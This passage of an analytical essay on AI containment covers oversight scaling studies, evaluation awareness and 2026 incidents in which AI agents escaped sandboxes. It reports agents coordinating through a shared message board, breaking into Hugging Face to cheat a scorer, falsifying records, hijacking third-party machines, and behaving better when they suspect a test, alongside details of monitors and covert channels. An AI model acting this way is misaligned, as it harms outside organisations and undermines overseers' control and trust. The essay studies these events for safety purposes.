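In the bottom row, early containment is the better choice. Experts disagree about which row is realistic. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. But David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% that January, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. If the total risk is at most 8%, the second-stage risk is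 also at most 8%.

Advocates of control hope that contained AI will help with alignment, but the calculations so far assume that work on one stage leaves the other unchanged. If containment halved the first risk and the resulting research also cut the second from 99% to 98%, the chance of survival would be 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, which is better than either improvement alone. But if containment made people overconfident or deprived them of useful warnings, and so raised the second risk to 99.1%, the chance would be 0.95 × 0.009 = 0.00855, which is worse than doing nothing. When the second risk is this high, the effect of early containment on later alignment work matters more than the early disasters it prevents.

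Wentworth adds that there may be more than two stages, with each generation of AI having to help align the next. If there were ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time.

### Whether an AI weak enough to contain is too weak to help

Yudkowsky doubts that contained AI could help anyone survive the later stage. According to *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, he argues that an AGI powerful enough to perform a "pivotal act", such as stopping anyone else from building an unaligned AGI, will not be "passively safe", because it will also be able to destroy the world. He argues that nobody has named a pivotal act that an AI weak enough to be safe could perform because no such act exists.

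This is plausible for a single decisive act, because an AI that could stop every other developer in the world could probably also overcome its own keepers. But it is hard to prove that no exception exists, and the summary's own comparison is to a nuclear reactor, which people use safely with the right precautions. More importantly, an AI can help without settling everything at once. Contained systems might provide time, evidence or research.

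Contained weaker systems could provide time by making superintelligence less urgent. Shlegeris and his colleagues argue that many important uses of AI do not need a wildly superintelligent system. If companies and governments could safely get most of what they wanted from weaker AI, they would have less reason to hurry. One critic objected that people would also use the contained AI to build superintelligence sooner, so alignment research would fall even further behind. The critic said control made much more sense alongside a pause. A defender of control answered that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options. Another suggested that a scheming AI would hold back more on safety research than on making AI more powerful, so control would help safety research more than it would help capabilities. But an early AI also has reason to want alignment solved, because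 a later superintelligence might destroy it along with humanity.

Even weak AI systems can provide evidence about AI safety while contained. Researchers already train models to misbehave in specific ways to study how this happens and whether their remedies work. A year after Wentworth's essay, one reader wrote that it had underestimated the chance that AIs weaker than a superintelligence would produce convincing evidence of the dangers of racing ahead, and that people who believed the evidence would be more careful. However, Wentworth doubts that findings about one generation of AI will hold for the next, let alone for superintelligence.

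Research is the most ambitious of the three. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, does not think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. As Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports, he hopes instead for the "much easier" task of building a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. Some of Wentworth's critics similarly want contained AI to help build slightly better successors that are at least as trustworthy as people. Those successors would then take over the safety work, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence in one step.

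The general claim that AI systems weaker than a superintelligence are "too weak to help" is already false. Such systems have proved important theorems and verified a large amount of software, and verified software could make containers more secure. But people could check that work without trusting the AI. Much of alignment research is closer to advice than to a theorem, and a contained AI could produce a lot of it without anyone knowing whether it is any good. Yudkowsky's claim might still hold for the research that matters most, but the reason would be that people cannot check the work, not that the AI is too weak to do it.

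### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

If control depends on a small gap, it would help to know how quickly it gets worse as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having AI models play games against each other. In each game, an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent. The researchers gave every model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

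p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, about 36% of the time when it is 100 points behind, and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

These ratings are for a particular game and do not rise one for one with general ability. The researchers measured general ability by the scores chatbots get when people compare their answers on a public website. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until it could play at all, then rise, and finally level off once extra ability made no difference. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest AI was 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. They allowed intermediate steps, in which each AI that had passed oversight would oversee a slightly stronger one, and chose the best number of steps for each game.

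| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing AIs is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | Overseer |

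At this gap, oversight mostly failed in three of the games. The figure for debate was much higher, but it was barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates generally fell further as the gap grew.

The last column is more encouraging because in three of the games, making both sides more capable helps the overseer more. In debate, the debaters' ratings hardly changed with general ability, while the judges' ratings rose. Even in Backdoor Code, more capable opponents produced working faults more often but were no better at disguising them. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight in which extra intelligence does little to help the opponent. For example, two superintelligent players will always draw at tic-tac-toe, and a superintelligence inside the box with four lamps can still light only one of them.

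The exact percentages should not be taken too seriously. The models were following instructions to play the villain, the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and another AI judged who won the wargames. The models are also now old. An AI might be better or worse at escaping than at role-playing an escape.

A later experiment found that how well a weaker AI can judge a stronger one depends on more than the gap in ability between them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker AIs judged whether stronger ones had solved programming and logic problems correctly. The judge heard either from the AI that had proposed the answer alone, or from that AI and a critic, which could agree or disagree. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairings of models, mainly because the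 judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no measurable difference in the other two.

One pairing that benefited had a very wide gap, in which the stronger AI could solve 62.5% of the problems by itself and the judge only 12.5%. One that did not benefit had a much narrower gap, 65.2% against 52.0%. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise, from only five pairings, that the critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the judges checked answers far less often once they had a critic.

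The result suggests that weak keepers can do much better with capable help, as people did when a weaker AI warned them about manipulation. But the critics in this experiment were free to give their honest opinion and had no reason to help the other AI. The keepers of a contained AI would need a critic that was both capable and on their side. A program could also check the answers to all the problems, so the experiment did not test the kind of research that worries Wentworth.

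### Whether anyone would know the gap had become too large

Control is meant to be temporary, so its users have to know when to stop relying on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight an AI project needs and the oversight it gets. Automating AI research could widen this gap by giving people more to oversee, or narrow it by giving them better tools. A company may also be able to oversee its AI properly but decide that doing so costs too much.

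The obvious way to measure a capability gap is to test the AI, but the tests may be too easy. AISI's longest hacking task would take a human expert 12 hours, and models with no cap on how much text they could process succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate their limit. An AI might also do badly on purpose. Passing a test of finding flaws shows that it can find flaws of that kind, but if it fails, it may be hiding the ability. Tests can therefore show that the gap is too large, but they cannot show that it is small enough unless the testers have some other reason to think the AI is trying.

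Such reasons are getting weaker. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts for AISI and found more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Much of today's oversight depends on features of current AI that may not last, such as reasoning in text that people can read. AISI judged in May 2026 that existing methods still largely worked well, but it warned in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that some loss of oversight "could go unnoticed", because few people routinely track the features that oversight depends on. By December AISI had started tracking them, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many were weakening, some faster than expected.

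An AI that recognises a test may behave differently during it. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, the company examined signals inside the model as well as the model's written output. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an AI judge concluded that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how the model's behaviour had changed, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can tell how far to discount the good results.

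Christiano doubts that companies' risk assessment is mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. Capabilities have so far grown in steps, which offers some hope. If keepers set a limit well below the point at which control stops working and compare each new model with the last, they do not need to find that point exactly. They would also have to treat an unclear result as a failure, as the cautious checker does when it rejects any program it cannot show to be safe.

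That rule would be hard to follow in practice. OpenAI's testers found that its model Astra could detect that it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

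## What the escapes of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had attacked other organisations' computers during tests. None of the models was a superintelligence, and professionals had set up the tests. The incidents are therefore evidence about P2 and P3, and about whether developers can contain weaker AI while the capability gap is small. But only some of the models broke out of a container, while others had internet access because someone had left it on.

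### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox without internet access, but all the agents could reach one shared internal service to install software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it puts around its public models to see the most these models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an unreleased research model.

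On May 12, two months before the attack, an agent left a note on the shared service during training, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the service as a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not grasp their significance.

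A second warning came on June 27, when a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to the agents. According to OpenAI's technical account, the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents carried on until their traffic crashed the shared service on July 4. OpenAI then repaired and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board, and restarted the tests on July 7.

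A day later the agents were back on the internet with a new message board. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. On July 19, 54 days after agents had first reached the internet, another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin shutting down the tests. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face had already detected the attack with help from its own AI and announced it without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

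METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

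The attack did not help the agents. They already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Some agents falsified parts of their own records to pass the check they expected, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. Other agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical.

METR looked mostly at the week from July 7 to 13. The records were so large that it had to read them with AI tools, which it says are often unreliable. METR did not examine the events in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, which has little reason to invent a story like that about itself.

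### Access left open by mistake

The Anthropic cases are different. Anthropic first disclosed three, involving Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model, and later a fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four happened during hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

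In the first three cases, models got into the live systems of three organisations. The fourth happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it at least six months later. The model accidentally broke its target, which made the exercise impossible, and tried eight times to quit but had no way to. It then gained administrator access to a third party's machine, viewed one person's private information and changed some settings. When Anthropic later questioned the model, its answers always described the machine as part of the exercise.

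Anthropic's agents were told to attack, but not to attack outsiders, although a commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) said they had done exactly what people told them. Anthropic has been uncertain how to describe the cases. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company told Congress the cases came from a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later retreated from this explanation.

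Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) lists Meta's model among those that broke out of containment, but TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reports that Meta blamed a configuration mistake that gave the model internet access. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its tests. One agent invented several people to get malicious code into a real software project, and persuaded a real maintainer to approve it. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, written in early August, concluded that only the Hugging Face case had involved an AI breaking out.

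Access left on by mistake is a human flaw in the container, so these cases support P2. They provide almost no evidence about P3, which concerns how well an AI can find a flaw that its keepers have tried to remove.

### What OpenAI changed, and the September breakout

OpenAI paused some training in August and put its largest planned training run on hold, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. It also began requiring automatic monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After any of the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

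OpenAI also moved the training of its most advanced models into an "offline world" built from saved web pages. On September 20, a model got out and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert, which a person acknowledged. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not. Staff were confused about whether it should have, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then paused this training until October 1.

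| Case | Intended limits | What the AI reached | Time before anyone stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | No internet, no contact between agents | The internet, Hugging Face and an OpenAI research cluster | 54 days, with a break of a few days in July |
| OpenAI, September | No live internet | An outside chatbot | About 2.5 hours |
| Anthropic, four cases | No internet, though a mistake left it on | Computers of outside organisations | Nobody stopped the January attack, and Anthropic found it months later |
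| UK AI Security Institute | Internet allowed, but not attacks on outsiders | A real software project and its maintainers | At least several days |

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its best hacking agents attack its containers. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also escaped from virtual machines and found covert channels in the hardware. But they found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI fixed what they found and kept the ban on live internet access. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that complete isolation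 is not yet feasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. It also reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal tests.

In November, OpenAI introduced a central off switch called Control Room. A model needs Control Room's permission to keep producing output, so a stop order works even if the program running the job ignores it. Output ends at most 35 seconds after the order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that if Control Room fails, every job loses permission.

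This is a good modern version of Turing's off switch, but a fast switch saves time only after someone decides to use it. In June, OpenAI's staff decided not to stop the test, and in September much of the delay came from confusion over what was supposed to happen. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

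### The case that containment already fails

Some people had predicted a breakout of this kind. 80,000 Hours recalls that in 2022 Ajeya Cotra, later one of METR's investigators, warned that models might exploit security flaws to get rewards, and that Yudkowsky and Soares expected an AI able to run its own code to escape its container. On this view, P3 already holds for systems well below superintelligence, and Hinton was right to expect worse from smarter ones. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

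The facts support this view. OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, but the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about. After the company rebuilt the shared service, the agents got out again in about a day. When it moved training offline, another model escaped from that setup. Olson, in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face*, points out that a sandbox is only software, and that the AI inside it specializes in breaking through software defenses. People who want to contain weaker AI hope that its operators will find most flaws before it does, but OpenAI learned of several from the agents that used them.

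Running more agents also makes an escape more likely. METR reports that the July test launched tens of thousands of them. If 20,000 agents each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. On average, two would get out if the agents were isolated from each other, but with a message board, every agent that reads about the discovery can follow. OpenAI's agents used the same shared service to reach both the internet and each other, so both kinds of isolation failed together.

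The agents' clumsiness is hard to reconcile with this view. They crashed the service they depended on, got in each other's way and attacked a company to get past a check that did not exist. They also planned much of this in writing. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, if they had been running on these tests. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had improved the monitors with the incident in mind. But OpenAI could have stopped the agents in May or June without any monitors.

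According to P3, the AI will use a flaw before its keepers *can* stop it. Here the keepers could have stopped it but didn't, which fits a human flaw under P2 better than an AI too fast or too clever to stop. A defender of the objection can reply that keepers normally fail to act even when they could, and that a superintelligence would probably not need better luck than these agents had. For someone who runs a container, the keepers' failure to act may be the more useful lesson.

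### The case that these were weak containers

Computer security experts were mostly less surprised by what the agents did than by the companies' poor oversight. Those who spoke to Axios said that agents had gone beyond their test environments before, but were surprised that AI laboratories lacked the controls to see it happening in real time. One expert told Scientific American that the agents had not invented a wholly new method of hacking, though they were unusually persistent and good at combining security flaws. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport called it "spectacularly negligent" to let such agents run for days unwatched.

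The cryptographer Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University is just as critical of the response. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), he notes that one OpenAI team saw the message board in May and did nothing, and that the security team acted only when the shared service crashed. Even then, he writes, that team applied a "band-aid" and rebuilt the machine without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

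James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, says security researchers had foreseen the threat. In the Harvard Gazette interview *When AI goes rogue*, he said his group had published work on making sandbox escapes harder a year earlier, when some people still dismissed the danger as science fiction. He also said that even the leading companies cannot guarantee that their models are aligned in every situation, which makes a good sandbox more important. He thinks it is not too late for rules that would require better sandboxes.

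Better containers exist. Olson thinks running the tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face, although this would be expensive and would slow researchers down. Hugging Face also detected the attack, and the companies repaired the flaws. On this view, the escapes of 2026 resulted from bad engineering, and people discovered and survived them, much like the helium leak at the Large Hadron Collider.

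The September breakout is the hardest fact for this view to explain, because by then OpenAI had every reason to be careful and had spent two months strengthening its defences. The view also has trouble explaining what OpenAI's agents found during the pause that followed, when they searched the remaining connections and discovered flaws in nearly all of them. Developers had kept those connections for purposes a careful company would want, such as logging and checking who was allowed in. If one of the richest AI companies builds weak containers, we can expect weak ones elsewhere too unless someone requires better.

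"Found and survived" also describes only the escapes that people found. Mickens points out that the public cannot verify the companies' accounts or know whether there were a hundred earlier escapes. Green reports that outside investigators are still finding traces of agents on public websites. OpenAI's agents were easy to notice partly because they were trying to fool a scorer and had no long-term plan to deceive their developers. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would presumably avoid noticeable actions such as crashing a server.

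Proponents of both views accept P2 for containers like these, but they disagree about whether good practice could keep up. The most useful evidence comes from the September breakout and the pause after it, because both followed the obvious repairs. Blocking failed again, but detection worked, and the response took hours instead of weeks. OpenAI's own hacking agents could get through some barriers, but they could not easily evade the monitors. That is encouraging for partial containment, provided the monitors can still read the models' reasoning, which AISI had found was getting harder.

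### Whether newer models are less inclined to leave

An AI that seldom tries to escape is easier to contain. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack computer systems during the same kind of evaluation. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, which OpenAI had left out of the July tests. This suggests that how often the model attacks depends heavily on how people set it up.

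Anthropic has measured something similar in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Because getting out was easy, the test measured the models' willingness to leave rather than their ability to. The improvement is therefore in alignment, and it doesn't show how strong a container must be to hold Mythos 5.2 when it does try to escape.

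These figures need the same caution as Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, because the model may behave better when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in half the scenarios and always behaved well in those, its rate in the others would be 6.2%, still far below 39%. If it instead suspected a test in 90% of the scenarios, its rate in the rest would be 31%, and most of the apparent improvement would disappear. Nobody knows how often it suspected a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

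In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour by its models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. METR reviewed the company's case in October 2026, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

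If the models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enough damage, as METR reasons, then its verdict becomes less reassuring with every more capable model, even if the containers get no worse.

### Breaking out and full escape

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four things that people tend to call "rogue AI": breaking in (getting into someone else's systems), breaking out (getting past the limits of one's own), full escape, and insider infiltration. AI agents did the first two in 2026. The other two were still hypothetical when he wrote in October, though he thought they might be close.

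In the Hugging Face case, the agents broke out but did not fully escape. They ran code on other people's servers, but the models that made their decisions were still running on computers under OpenAI's control, so the agents could not continue once OpenAI stopped the test runs. If a model had copied itself to machines that OpenAI could not reach, stopping the runs would not have been enough, and there would have been no permission for Control Room to withdraw.

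The sandbox failed to keep the agents off the internet, but the off switch still worked once someone used it. This counts against P4, because people could still end the attack after the container had partly failed. It is weaker evidence that developers could prevent a full escape, because METR's account of the agents' motives gives no sign that they wanted to run anywhere else. They wanted to pass a test, and they could do that only by staying in it.
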